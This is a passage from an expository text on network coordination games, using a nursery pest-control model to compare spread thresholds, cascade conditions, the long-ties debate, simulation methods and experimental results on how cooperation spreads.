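Suppose each nursery on a large ring is linked to the r nearest nurseries on either side, and r + 1 adjacent nurseries cooperate. The nursery just outside this block has r neighbours in it and r beyond it. Half its neighbours cooperate, so it joins at a payment of 1. The next nursery then faces the same choice. The nurseries at the ends of the block also have half their neighbours cooperating, so they have no reason to stop cooperating.

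The spread threshold is therefore 1 for any number of neighbours, but the starting block must be longer when there are more neighbours. It needs two nurseries when r = 1 and six when r = 5. Morris credits the two-neighbour case to Ellison (1993) and shows that the share needed is still one half when each player on the line interacts with more nearby players.

Morris also proves that, on any network, behaviour can spread from a finite group to an infinite population only if half of an agent's neighbours, or fewer, are enough to persuade it. A mixed link connects a cooperator to a non-cooperator. At a payment below 1, a nursery starts cooperating only if more than half of its neighbours already do. This removes more mixed links than it creates, so their number falls each time and the spread has to stop. If every nursery has eight neighbours, four initial cooperators have at most 32 mixed links,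 and each new cooperator reduces the total by at least two, so they can win over at most 16 others, however large the network is.

### The effect of one random link

Now give the nursery just outside the block a random link to a nursery that does nothing. Only r of its 2r + 1 neighbours cooperate, so the payment it needs is

p = 6 − 10r/(2r + 1).

This is 2.67 when r = 1, 2.00 when r = 2 and 1.45 when r = 5. Extra local links weaken the effect because the random link is then a smaller part of the neighbourhood.

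A single random link can block the spread of cooperation in both directions, but only while the nursery at the far end of the link isn't cooperating. On the clock face of twelve nurseries with a trading link between 12 and 6, suppose that 2 and 3 cooperate first. At a payment of 1, nurseries 1, 4 and 5 join. Nurseries 12 and 6 then each have one cooperating neighbour out of three, and cooperation spreads no further until the payment reaches 2.67. If 12 and 1 are the first cooperators instead, a payment of 1 is enough for the whole ring to join, provided that 12 keeps cooperating until 11 joins.

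With many random links, a small block hardly grows. Adding 128 random links to the ring of 256 nurseries leaves about 37% of the nurseries without one. At payments between 1 and 2.67, a block grows until it meets a nursery that has a random link, by which point it has gained an average of only about 0.6 nurseries on each side.

### Calculating the threshold for a known network

If the links are known, one can calculate the spread threshold for any set of first cooperators. At each step, one finds the non-cooperator who needs the smallest payment to join, records that payment and counts the agent as a cooperator. Once everyone has joined, the largest recorded payment is the threshold. Neary proves that if players switch only towards cooperation, the order in which they switch does not affect the final state. The method assumes that the first cooperators do not stop cooperating before their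 neighbours join.

The largest payment is usually the one needed to persuade a group whose members have most of their links to one another. Morris defines a group's cohesion as the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group. A group of nurseries that do nothing can keep doing nothing at payment p if its cohesion is above (4 + p)/10. In the earlier example of two fully linked groups of five with one link between them, each group has a cohesion of 80%. If one group cooperates, the other does nothing until the payment reaches 4.

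For each of several infinite networks, Morris calculates the share of neighbours at which behaviour can only just spread. In the nursery game, these shares give the following payments.

| Network | Spread threshold, k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Line, links to the nearest agents | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Square grid (with diagonal links when k = 8) | 3.50 | 2.25 |
| Row of fully linked groups, one link per agent to each adjacent group | 3.50 | 4.75 |
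| Tree, with no closed loops | 3.50 | 4.75 |

Going from four neighbours to eight leaves the threshold unchanged on the line, lowers it on the grid and raises it on the other two networks. The threshold falls on the grid because the diagonal links give a nursery next to a straight front of cooperators three neighbours in the front instead of one.

The row of groups shows that clustering alone does not make cooperation spread easily. With eight neighbours, more than half the pairs of an agent's neighbours are linked to each other, yet the threshold is as high as on a tree. Most of an agent's links stay within its own group, and only one leads to the adjacent group where the cooperators are. For cooperation to spread easily, neighbourhoods have to overlap in the direction it is moving.

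Morris gives two conditions that together bring the required share close to one half. The number of agents within n steps must grow less than exponentially with n, and agents far from the start must have roughly the same share of their neighbours on the side nearer to it. Random links break the first condition because they make the number of agents within n steps grow exponentially.

### The cascade condition for random networks

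On a large random network where every nursery has k neighbours, there are few short loops near the first cooperators. A nursery that cooperation reaches therefore usually has just one cooperating neighbour, and it joins only if

p ≥ 6 − 10/k.

This is the threshold for a tree: 3.5 with four neighbours and 4.75 with eight.

Most random networks contain agents of different degrees. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, derived the cascade condition that Dall'Asta uses and that helped to explain how lapses spread in the pest-control model. Watts's agents switch once a given share of their neighbours have switched, and they never switch back. With P(k) as the share of agents with k neighbours, z as the average degree and F(1/k) as the chance that one neighbour out of k is enough, cascades are possible when the sum over all k of

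[kP(k)/z] × F(1/k) × (k − 1)

is greater than 1.

Each factor describes one step in following a random link from an agent that has just switched. The agent at the other end has k neighbours with probability kP(k)/z, which gives more weight to well-connected agents. It switches with probability F(1/k) and can then influence its k − 1 other neighbours. The sum is the average number of new links the cascade reaches for each link it follows, much like the average number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If the sum is above 1, the cascade can keep growing.

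Watts calls an agent vulnerable if one cooperating neighbour is enough to make it cooperate. When every nursery receives the same payment p, those with at most 10/(6 − p) neighbours are vulnerable. Watts's main example uses a required share of 0.18, which corresponds to a payment of 4.2, so nurseries with up to five neighbours are vulnerable. If links join pairs of agents at random, the condition then holds for average degrees between about 1.0 and 5.8.

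Cascades fail below and above this range for different reasons. On a very sparse network, nearly every agent is vulnerable, but the links form only small, separate groups, so a cascade soon stops. Links connect almost everyone on a very dense network, but nearly all agents have too many neighbours for one cooperating neighbour to make them switch. The factor k(k − 1) grows with degree while F(1/k) falls, so the range has both a lower and an upper limit.

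The next table uses the condition to find the lowest payment at which one nursery can set off a large cascade.

| Average degree | Links between random pairs | Same degree for all nurseries |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.50 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| 6 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 8 | 4.57 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 4.75 | 5.00 |

The threshold rises with the average degree in both columns. Variation in degree raises the threshold when the average is low and lowers it when the average is high. When the average is three or four, most links lead to nurseries with more neighbours than average, which are harder to persuade. When the average is eight or ten, no nursery of average degree is vulnerable at the payments in the middle column, but enough nurseries have fewer neighbours to form a connected route through the network.

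In Watts's calculations, networks in which a few agents had very many links were much less prone to cascades than random networks with the same average degree. But differences in the share of neighbours that agents required widened the range in which cascades were possible. Watts explains that an agent who is vulnerable because it requires only a small share can still have many links and pass the behaviour on, whereas one who is vulnerable because it has few neighbours cannot pass it on to many others.

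Near the upper limit, cascades are possible but rare. Most starts fail immediately, but one that reaches a connected group of vulnerable agents spreads to almost the whole network. In Watts's simulations with 1,000 agents and an average degree of 6.14, this happened for one start in 1,000. A few failed pilot schemes are therefore weak evidence that cooperation cannot spread through a dense network.

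Two of Watts's assumptions matter for nurseries. He assumes that the first agent never switches back, but a nursery that cooperates alone loses money at any payment below 6, so it would need support until enough neighbours joined. His condition also assumes that the network has no short loops near that agent. On a ring with four neighbours each, nobody is vulnerable at a payment of 2, so the condition rules out a cascade, but cooperation would still spread from three adjacent cooperators to the whole ring.

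### Do long links help or hinder?

Sociologists have debated the same problem in terms of long and short ties. News of a job can pass through a single acquaintance, so a tie to a distant part of the network helps it spread faster. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) argues that this does not carry over to complex contagions, which are behaviours that people adopt only after several of their contacts have. A long tie usually connects a distant person to just one adopter, and nobody else near that person has adopted the behaviour.

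On a ring where each agent has four neighbours and adopts once two of them have, two adjacent adopters are enough to start the spread. The agent just outside the block always has two neighbours in it, so the block grows by one agent on each side per round. Moving the link between that agent and the second-nearest one in the block leaves the outside agent with only one adopting neighbour. The next agent out also has only one, so the spread stops on that side. A second break on the other side stops it altogether. Spreading the behaviour to a distant part of the ring takes three long links, with two going to the same agent and the third to one of that agent's neighbours.

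Centola (2013) reached a similar conclusion about collective action in *Homophily, networks, and critical mass*. In that model, people form local coalitions to start something like a strike, and a coalition acts only if every member is willing, a requirement that resembles the weakest-link rule. Adding weak ties could prevent a large enough group from forming.

*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2018; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024) challenged this view by letting agents occasionally adopt too early. An agent with two adopting neighbours always adopts, and an agent with only one adopts with a small probability q in each round. Once an agent has adopted, it never reverts.

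They compared the ring in which each agent has four neighbours with a network that has the same average degree but half its links placed at random. The second network combines a cycle, in which each agent has one neighbour on either side, with a random graph that adds two links per agent on average. They also studied the full ring with random links added. For n agents, ignoring factors that change very slowly with n, the number of rounds needed to reach everyone grows as follows.

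| Network | Early adoption | Rounds grow in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, four neighbours | None | n |
| The same ring plus random links | None | n^(2/3) |
| Cycle joined with a random graph | None | Never reaches everyone |
| Cycle joined with a random graph | Probability q | √n/q |

Two processes together produce the last result. Early adoptions slowly extend a block of adopters along the cycle, and each new agent at either end takes an average of 1/q rounds to join. A block of L agents also has about 2L random links to agents elsewhere, so the expected number of outside agents who receive two of them is roughly 2L²/n. Once L is around √n, some distant agent is likely to have two adopting neighbours, and a new block starts there. The first block takes a time proportional to √n/q to reach that length.

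On the full ring with added random links, the block grows by one agent per round at each end without any errors, but a lone distant adopter is not enough to start a new block. That takes Centola and Macy's three links, which become likely only when the block has about n^(2/3) agents. Even so, error-free spread is faster than on a ring without random links, as long as the local links remain in place.

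In simulations with 1,000 agents, the cycle with random links was faster than the ring when q was above about 0.0074. Without errors, the ring takes about 500 rounds. For n = 1,000 and q = 0.0074, √n/q is about 4,300 rounds, so the expression shows how the time grows with the size of the network, not how long a given network takes. The analysis behind it also assumes that early adoption happens only along the cycle. In the simulated networks, early adoption could also happen along random links, which reaches distant agents much faster.

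The result holds only when the number of random links is well above √n, or about 32 in a network of 1,000. When Eckles and colleagues moved the ring's second-neighbour links one by one, the first moves slowed the spread. Each gap adds an average wait of 1/q rounds, and there are too few random links for two to meet at the same agent. Behaviour that requires more adopting neighbours also needs more errors. For a requirement of two neighbours, the proof needs q to be well above 1/√n, and for three, well above 1/n^(1/3). With 1,000 agents, these thresholds are about 3% and 10%. The simulated crossover for two neighbours is below 3%, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

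Eckles and colleagues also added links to real social networks, including those of 175 villages in rural China and 40 American colleges, and simulated adoption on them. Agents with one adopting neighbour adopted with probability 0.05 per round. Adding 10% more links at random shortened the time to reach 90% of people more than adding 10% between people who already shared contacts. In the Chinese villages, 10% more random links shortened it more than 25% more local ones. The comparison depends on the assumed error rate and on the assumption that adopters never give up, though lowering the error rate to 0.001 did not change the ranking.

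### Fixed numbers and fixed shares

Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for adoption. Eckles and colleagues assume in their proofs that an agent adopts once a fixed number of its neighbours have adopted. They acknowledge that if adoption instead requires a fixed share of neighbours, a badly placed link can hold back the spread.

On a ring where each nursery has four neighbours, two cooperators are half the neighbours, which is enough at a payment of 1 under the share rule. Adding two random links per nursery raises the number of neighbours to six. If two cooperators are still enough, cooperation spreads faster than before. Under the share rule, however, a nursery at the edge of the block of cooperators now needs three cooperating neighbours at the same payment. Only two of its neighbours are in the block, so cooperation stops spreading unless the payment rises to 2.67.

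The difference in rules does not explain everything, because Eckles and colleagues also simulated a fixed share of one half on the real networks, with early adoption still possible, and random links again reduced the time to spread. In a connected network where agents sometimes adopt too early and never switch back, everyone adopts eventually, so there is no spread threshold and links can affect only the speed.

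### Speed and threshold are different questions

Even on a network with a high spread threshold, cooperation can still spread quickly once the payment exceeds that threshold. We can compare 1,000 nurseries under the share rule on a ring and on a random network, with four neighbours per nursery in both. We assume that there are no errors and that the first cooperators, a small group of adjacent nurseries, keep cooperating.

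| Payment | Ring | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Does not spread | Does not spread |
| From 1 to just under 3.5 | About 500 rounds | Does not spread |
| From 3.5 | About 250 rounds | Fewer than 10 rounds |

A government that can afford only 2 per nursery would do better on the ring, but with 4 per nursery it would get results far sooner on the random network. Centola and Macy's argument applies to the middle row, where one cooperating neighbour is not enough. In that row, the errors that Eckles and colleagues describe can have some of the same effect as a larger payment.

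Claims that clustering makes complex contagions spread "faster and further" tend to blur this distinction. According to *Transition from simple to complex contagion in collective decision-making*, the evidence for these claims came from cascades that eventually reached nearly everyone, and researchers had paid little attention to how fast behaviour spreads early on.

Whether errors can replace part of the payment depends on how easily agents change their minds. Suppose nursery managers make errors by the same formula as in the pest-control model, with an accuracy of λ = 2, and the payment is 2. A manager with one cooperating neighbour out of four then cooperates by mistake 4.7% of the time, well above the simulated crossover of 0.74%. But if that manager reconsiders in the next round, with the same neighbours, there is a 95% chance of stopping, so the mistake adds almost nothing to the adjacent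 block of cooperators.

Eckles and colleagues found that long links lose their advantage if agents reconsider freely in every round. Their proof allows some agents to give up, but only with a probability per round well below 1/√n, which is about 3% for 1,000 agents. That may be realistic for a nursery that has built a quarantine area, since it has already spent most of the money. It is less realistic for one that pays for spraying every season and can stop at any time. That nursery's payment has to be high enough for the neighbours it actually has.

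## Simulating the threshold and comparing it with a well-mixed population

The formulas for the spread threshold apply to rings, a few other regular networks and large random networks. Most of them assume that cooperation starts in one place and that agents make no errors. Other networks and starting points require simulation, which can also show the range of payments over which the outcome depends on how many agents cooperate at the start.

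### A procedure for finding the thresholds

The following steps use the nursery payoffs and the share rule, but they work for the other payoff rules too.

1. Fix the payoffs and the revision rule. For a first run, let one randomly chosen nursery at a time switch to the better reply, without errors.
2. For each degree, generate at least 50 networks of 1,000 or more nurseries. Do this separately for each share of random links, and introduce those links by swapping, so that no nursery's degree changes.
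3. On each network, start once with 80% of nurseries cooperating and once with 20%. Scatter the cooperators at random, then repeat the runs with the cooperators in one block.
4. Run each start at a range of payments until nobody wants to switch, and record the final share of cooperators in every run.
5. Find the lowest payment at which cooperation usually persists from the high start (the survival threshold) and the lowest at which it usually takes over from the low start (the spread threshold). Report both, because between them the outcome depends on the start.

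A fully linked network is a good first test of the program, since starts of 80% and 20% should give thresholds of −2 and 4.

Tomassini and Pestelacci (2018) used a similar method in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*. Their networks had about 1,000 agents with six neighbours on average. They used seven starting shares, from 0% to 100%, and ran each with no errors and with an error rate of 2%. Agents revised one at a time, about 5,000 times each, before any averaging began. Each result came from 50 runs, with a new network for each run except when they used a real network of co-authors. Fifty runs can miss rare outcomes. If cooperation takes over in 1% of runs, there is a 60% chance that it will take over in none of the 50.

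The payments need not be closely spaced if all nurseries have the same degree and make no errors. With four neighbours, a nursery's choice changes only when the payment passes −4, −1.5, 1, 3.5 or 6, so it is enough to test one payment in each gap. *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games* (Buskens and Snijders, 2015) shows that simulated results stay constant between such values. There are more of these values when nurseries have different degrees.

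One can also raise the payment slowly and then lower it, starting each step from the final state of the previous one. The share of cooperators should jump up at one payment and fall back at a lower one. Dall'Asta finds such a hysteresis loop in a model where agents on a random network learn from past payoffs, but the loop disappears if they forget those payoffs fast enough.

Without errors, however, this method gives the same answer on every network. If nobody cooperates, no nursery has a reason to start until the payment reaches 6, and if everybody cooperates, none has a reason to stop until the payment falls below −4. To see whether a small change grows, we therefore have to allow errors or switch a few nurseries by hand at each payment level.

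### Faults and their signs

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| The run stops too early | Doubling its length changes the result |
| There is only one starting share | The results give one threshold and no interval |
| All agents revise at once | The share of cooperators alternates between two values |
| The results give only the average over runs | The average is near one half, but single runs end near 0% or 100% |
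| Degree and randomness change together | The denser networks also have more random links |
| The results give the average degree without its spread | Networks with the same average degree behave differently |

The risk of stopping a simulation too early is greatest on local networks. Suppose 10,000 nurseries on a ring have four neighbours each and the payment is 2. A single block of cooperators grows by one nursery at each end per round, so it needs about 5,000 rounds to take over the ring. After 1,000 rounds, about 20% of nurseries cooperate, which could be mistaken for a stable mixture.

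Simulations with errors need much longer runs. Tomassini and Pestelacci found that even with errors, populations did not always settle on the risk-dominant action, although theory predicts that they should in the very long run. They warn that results from a limited run on a finite network may not match that prediction.

When agents all revise at the same time, they can enter cycles unrelated to the payment. If only one of two linked nurseries cooperates and both keep choosing the better reply to the other's last action, they swap actions forever. In one version of Buskens and Snijders's simulations, 9.4% of starts ended in a cycle between two states. Letting agents revise one at a time removes these cycles.

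Single runs can end very differently even when their average is the same. Tomassini and Pestelacci made two actions equally profitable and started with half the agents on each. The final share of agents taking each action, averaged over runs, stayed near one half on both scale-free networks and networks modelled on real friendships. On scale-free networks, single runs often ended with all agents taking the same action. On the friendship networks, single runs ended in a mixture because closely linked communities had settled on different actions.

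### Two kinds of full mixing

A "well-mixed" simulation can link every agent to every other or have each agent meet a few random others in each round, and the two can give quite different results. At a payment of 1.5, a nursery needs 45% of its neighbours to cooperate. If all nurseries are linked, cooperation takes over from any starting share above 45%. If each nursery responds to four others drawn at random in every round, two cooperators out of four are enough, and cooperation takes over from any starting share above about 23%.

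The next table compares each network with a large, fully linked population. "Cheaper" means that the network needs a lower payment than the fully linked population does.

| Rule | Threshold | Full mixing | Network with k neighbours each | Effect of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Individual, 80% trust | 6 | 6 − 10(0.8)^k | Cheaper |
| Share rule | Individual, even odds | 1 | 1 | None |
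| Share rule, better replies | Spread from a few cooperators | 6 | 6 − 10/k if links are random | Cheaper |
| Share rule, better replies | Survival after a few lapses | −4 | 10/k − 4 if links are random | Dearer |
| Share rule, better replies with errors | Long-run selection | 1 | 1 | None |
| Share rule, death-birth copying | Long-run selection | 1 | 1 − 5/k | Cheaper |
| Two cooperators are enough | Individual, 30% trust | −4 | 2.52 for k = 4 | Dearer |

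Under the weakest-link rule, errors widen the gap between the payment needed on the network and that needed in a well-mixed population. Suppose managers have no memory and an accuracy of λ = 1. In a large, fully linked population, somebody always lapses and everybody sees it, so keeping 90% of nurseries cooperating takes a payment of 8.2. On a ring where each nursery has two neighbours, lapses die out at payments above about 5.1.

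The comparison reverses if full mixing means new partners in every round. Managers who meet two random nurseries and know that 80% of all nurseries cooperate need no payment. On the ring, without errors or memory, cooperation survived only at a payment of 6, because a manager next to a lapsed nursery keeps the same neighbour in the next round.

Under the share rule with better replies, random networks lower the payment needed to start cooperation and raise the payment needed to keep it, compared with a well-mixed population. The survival threshold in the table comes from Dall'Asta's condition for lapses, which mirrors the cascade condition for cooperation. A few lapses can spread if one lapsed neighbour out of k is enough to make a nursery stop, which happens at payments below 10/k − 4. The outcome depends on the starting state at payments between −1.5 and 3.5 with four neighbours, and between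 −2.75 and 4.75 with eight. On a ring where each nursery has two neighbours, both thresholds are 1, so there is no such interval.

### From gradual to sudden change

Dall'Asta's simulations on Watts–Strogatz networks show how this dependence on the initial state develops. Each case had 1,000 runs with 10,000 agents, who chose better replies without errors. Agents needed 45% of their neighbours to cooperate before they would cooperate themselves, the same threshold that nurseries have at a payment of 1.5. In one set of runs, 1% of the links were moved and the average degree ranged from 6 to 20. In the other, the average degree was 4 and the share of moved links ranged from 1% to 90%.

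On a mostly local network with few neighbours, the population could settle at almost any level of cooperation, and the final share of cooperators rose gradually with the starting share. With enough neighbours or random links, the final share instead jumped once the starting share passed a critical value.

A random link to a non-cooperator hinders the spread of cooperation less when nurseries have more local neighbours, which helps to explain the effect of degree. Spreading past such a link takes a payment of 2.00 with four local neighbours, 1.56 with eight and 1.29 with sixteen. At a payment of 1.5, a block of cooperators therefore stops at these links when the degree is 8 or less.

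On a network of degree 4, moving 1% of the links gives about 200 of the 10,000 nurseries an extra link. These nurseries divide the ring into roughly 200 stretches, and cooperation takes over only the stretches that start with enough adjacent cooperators. More stretches meet this condition when the starting share of cooperators is higher, so the total number of cooperators rises gradually with that share. At degree 16 or 20, an extra link rarely stops a block of cooperators from spreading, and one successful block can take over most of the network.

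Dall'Asta found a similar change on rings of fully linked groups, with a required share of 30%. The final share rose more steeply with the starting share when the groups were larger. If 20% of agents cooperate at the start, about 12% of groups of ten contain at least four cooperators, enough for the rest of the group to start cooperating. Fewer than 1% of groups of 100 contain the 31 needed. As the starting share rises, small groups therefore switch to cooperation one by one, while large groups all switch at almost the same starting share.

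Populations can also get stuck with little cooperation. On a random network where each nursery has four neighbours, two cooperating neighbours are enough to make a nursery cooperate at payments from 1 to just under 3.5. The nurseries on any closed loop can then keep one another cooperating while no one else cooperates. Dall'Asta shows that the number of such equilibria grows exponentially with the number of agents, and that better-reply dynamics starting from little cooperation usually end in one of them.

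Long-run selection nevertheless favours full cooperation at any payment above 1. Agents who act on less information make more random switches, which helped cooperation in Dall'Asta's learning simulations. Agents who updated after only a few rounds reached full cooperation over a considerably wider range of required shares than those who averaged over many.

When Dall'Asta raised the required share to 55%, which corresponds to a payment of 0.5, doing nothing became risk-dominant and random links had a different effect. If at least half the agents cooperated at the start, moving more links made full cooperation more likely. Blocks of non-cooperators grow on a ring at this payment, but random links to cooperators can stop them. A few random links therefore hinder whichever action would otherwise spread from block to block.

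These comparisons do not fully separate the effects of degree and randomness. Moving 1% of the links moves 300 at degree 6 but 1,000 at degree 20. Moving more links also makes degrees less equal, even when the average degree stays constant. At an average degree of 4, the standard deviation of degree rises from about 0.2 with 1% of links moved to 1.4 with 90% moved.

### Density helps only at some payments

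Buskens and Snijders compared 112,614 networks of 2 to 25 agents, using regression to separate the effect of density (the share of possible links that exist) from the effects of other network features. Agents were equally likely to start with either action and moved gradually towards the better reply. The study measures risk as the share of neighbours who must cooperate for cooperation to be the better reply. In the nursery game this share is (6 − p)/10, so the study's results can be converted directly into payments.

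| Payment | Change in the average share of cooperators as density goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Below −0.67 | About +1 percentage point |
| −0.67 to 0 | +2 points |
| Above 0 and below 1 | +20 points |
| Exactly 1 | None |
| Above 1 and below 2 | −20 points |
| 2 to 2.67 | −2 points |
| Above 2.67 | About −1 point |

Buskens and Snijders simulated only the payments below 1. The other rows follow from their proof that the results are symmetric, which means that if the two actions exchange their risks, whatever helped one now helps the other. At a payment of exactly 1 the risks are equal, so no feature of the network can favour either action on average.

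Density therefore helps the action that is not risk-dominant, but only when the payment is close to 1. Chance explains part of this. In a fully linked group of 25 with no payment, cooperation is certain to take over if at least 16 agents start with it, which happens in about 11% of random starts. Among 1,000 fully linked agents, a random start almost never has the required 60% cooperating. The benefit of density in small groups may therefore not appear in large populations that start evenly divided.

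The payment mattered more than density. With no payment, an average of 8% of agents ended up cooperating. The average was 27% just below a payment of 1 and, by symmetry, is 73% just above it. At payments between 0 and 1, whether agents had an odd or even number of neighbours also mattered more than density. The predicted difference between networks with only odd numbers of neighbours and those with only even numbers was 30 percentage points, because the required share is rounded up to a whole number of neighbours.

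Segmentation, meaning division into groups with few links between them, reduced cooperation at payments between 0 and 1 by keeping it from spreading. At payments between −0.67 and 0, it raised cooperation by protecting small groups of cooperators from the rest of the network.

### Which convention survives when agents have few neighbours

Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, appear to reach a more favourable result for sparse networks. They study birth-death copying under weak selection on random networks where everyone has the same degree. They count a convention as stable if agents who follow it have higher fitness than the few who do not, and if those few are less likely to take over than they would be by chance alone. In an example with three conventions, only the one with the highest payoff when two of its followers meet is stable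 below a critical degree.

Their formulas for two actions show that this does not hold for every coordination game. In a large population with the nursery payoffs, cooperation is stable against a single non-cooperator if

p > 10/(3k) − 2/3.

Doing nothing is stable against a single cooperator if p is below both 6 − 10/(k − 1) and 8/3 − 10/(3k). The next table compares the resulting intervals with those for better replies on random networks. Inside each interval, either action can persist once established.

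| Neighbours | Birth-death copying | Better replies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 to 1.00 | −0.67 to 2.67 |
| 4 | 0.17 to 1.83 | −1.50 to 3.50 |
| 8 | −0.25 to 2.25 | −2.75 to 4.75 |
| Very many | −0.67 to 2.67 | −4.00 to 6.00 |

At a payment of 2, only cooperation is stable under birth-death copying if nurseries have three to five neighbours, and both actions are stable if they have six or more. With no payment, only inaction is stable with three to five neighbours, even though mutual cooperation pays 10 and mutual inaction pays 6. In this game, having few neighbours favours the risk-dominant action, which is cooperation only when the payment is above 1.

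The intervals in both columns widen as degree rises. This fits the sudden jumps that Dall'Asta found on denser networks and Buskens and Snijders's finding that density helps the riskier action. Their width still depends on the revision rule, so simulating copying cannot give the thresholds for managers who choose better replies.

### When those who do nothing also benefit

In the nursery game, only those who pay for control can gain from it. *Threshold Games and Cooperation on Multiplayer Graphs* (Mikkelsen and Bach, 2016) instead studies groups in which everyone, including those who contribute nothing, receives a reward if enough members cooperate. Each simulated population had 300 agents, who moved towards whichever action had earned more among the players they met. The well-mixed population formed new groups at random, while each group on the networks consisted of an agent and its neighbours.

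Contributing changes an agent's reward only if the group is exactly one cooperator short. Suppose a group of N needs two cooperators and each of the others cooperates with probability x. The chance that exactly one of them does is

(N − 1)x(1 − x)^(N − 2).

A member's chance of making the difference is highest at x = 1/(N − 1), where it equals 44% in a group of four and 40% in a group of seven. In a well-mixed population, cooperation cannot last if its cost as a share of the reward exceeds this maximum. With a reward of 10 and a cost of 6 − p, the payment p must be at least 1.56 for groups of four and 1.98 for groups of seven. Larger groups need a larger payment because each member is less likely to make the difference. In the nursery game with a fixed number of required cooperators, by contrast, larger neighbourhoods need a smaller payment, because a nursery can benefit only if it pays for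 control itself.

Mikkelsen and Bach found that most network structures lowered the highest cost at which cooperation could persist, so they would raise the payment needed. The most local rings lowered it most, while random networks came close to full mixing over part of the range. They attribute this to agents on a clustered network behaving like members of a much smaller population, where chance has larger effects. When cooperators and defectors coexist, the number of cooperators fluctuates and sometimes falls too low to recover. Once nobody cooperates, these fluctuations stop, so they cannot bring cooperation back.

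To test this, they matched each network with the well-mixed population that behaved most like it. A simple estimate based on clustering and the numbers of neighbours and neighbours' neighbours had a correlation of 0.7 with that population's size. This supports the explanation, though clustering and neighbourhood size could also affect cooperation in other ways. The result gives no reason to expect local links to harm cooperation in a stag hunt, where a block of cooperators can grow along a ring.

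### When agents punish neighbours who stop

Dall'Asta, Marsili and Pin (2011), in *Collaboration in Social Networks*, find that having more neighbours favours cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opposite of the result in the copying models. Their agents are patient and cooperate only as long as certain neighbours do. A threat to stop cooperating must be credible, so an agent threatens only as many neighbours as it needs cooperation from. If three agents are all linked and one cooperating neighbour is enough to cover the cost of cooperating, two of them will keep cooperating whatever the third does, so the third can safely contribute nothing.

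The number of neighbours who must punish a defector is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit from one cooperating neighbour, rounded up. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the nursery game, with four neighbours and a separate cost for each link, this is 0.4(6 − p), rounded up, where p is the payment. At payments from 3.5 to just under 6, one punishing neighbour is enough, and isolated pairs can cooperate. At payments from 1 to just under 3.5, two are needed, and closed loops can cooperate.

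Below 1, down to −1.5, each cooperator needs three cooperating neighbours. On a random network where everyone has four neighbours, Dall'Asta and colleagues find that such equilibria exist only if at least about 80% of all agents cooperate. A single defection is then likely to end cooperation across the whole network.

Dall'Asta and colleagues counted equilibria on random networks and found that the most common ones contain a larger share of cooperators when the average degree is higher, even if costs rise in proportion to degree. We cannot tell from this count which equilibrium agents will reach from a given start, and Dall'Asta and colleagues note that learning to coordinate on one can be very difficult. In the copying models, by contrast, agents never threaten anyone and may copy a successful defector.

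At each payment, the nursery stag hunt requires the same number of cooperating neighbours as the repeated game, but full cooperation is less fragile in the stag hunt. With no payment, a nursery with four neighbours needs three of them to cooperate. If everyone cooperates and one nursery lapses, each of its neighbours still has three cooperating neighbours, so none stops. In the repeated game, a cooperator whose cost requires three punishers has exactly three, so it stops if it loses any one of them.

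## Checking the predictions against people and language models

The thresholds so far assume agents who follow a fixed rule, but people and language models may not. Experiments can test whether extra neighbours make cooperation harder under the weakest-link rule, make no difference under the share rule, and make it easier when a fixed number of cooperators is enough. In the coordination games below, cooperating means choosing the action that leads to the payoff-dominant equilibrium instead of the safe action.

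### When the lowest effort counts

In a minimum-effort game, each member of a group chooses a level of effort, and their payoff depends on that level and on the lowest level in the group. Any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. The highest level pays everyone most, but a member who chooses it loses out if anyone else chooses less. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) compared pairs with large groups in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. The pairs settled on the equilibrium that paid most, while the large groups settled on the one with the least risk and the lowest pay.

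This is the weakest-link rule in a fully linked group, where each member's degree is one less than the group size. Someone who thinks every other member is 90% likely to work hard would put the chance of success at 90% in a pair but 23% in a group of fifteen. The result therefore fits the prediction that extra neighbours raise the incentive needed.

However, group size changed along with degree and could have its own effect. Someone who keeps working hard can eventually persuade a single partner to do the same, but one person's persistence cannot raise the minimum effort in a large group.

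### Two neighbours or four

In *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000) separated some of these effects in six games with 432 students at the University of Karlsruhe. A student who cooperated earned 90 beside a cooperator and 10 beside someone who played safe. A student who played safe earned 60 beside a cooperator and 80 beside someone who also played safe. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if a neighbour is more than 70% likely to cooperate, which is the same threshold as for nurseries charged 1 a round.

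Each student chose one action for all neighbours and earned either the average or the lowest of the resulting payoffs. The same group played for 20 rounds. After each round, students learned how many of their neighbours had cooperated. Students on a circle or grid did not know its shape or size. Eight separate groups played each game.

| Payoff | Network | Neighbours | Students | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated over 20 rounds |
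|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Groups of 3, fully linked | 2 | 24 | 71% | 85% |
| Lowest | Circles of 8 | 2 | 64 | 53% | 25% |
| Average | Groups of 3, fully linked | 2 | 24 | 75% | 88% |
| Average | Circles of 8 | 2 | 64 | 69% | 72% |
| Average | Circles of 16 | 4 | 128 | 53% | 66% |
| Average | Grids of 16 | 4 | 128 | 49% | 39% |

The fourth and fifth rows show the effect of degree. Students with four neighbours cooperated less in the first round than students with two, but the gap closed after a few rounds. Cooperation rates over the whole game, 72% and 66%, did not differ significantly. This agrees with the share rule, under which the individual threshold does not depend on degree.

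If everyone chooses the better reply to the last round, a student with two neighbours will cooperate only if both of them did, while a student with four needs only three to have cooperated. A single lapse then gives two students a reason to stop when everyone has two neighbours, but gives nobody a reason when everyone has four. Contrary to this prediction, Berninghaus and colleagues found no sign that having four neighbours protects cooperation from a single lapse.

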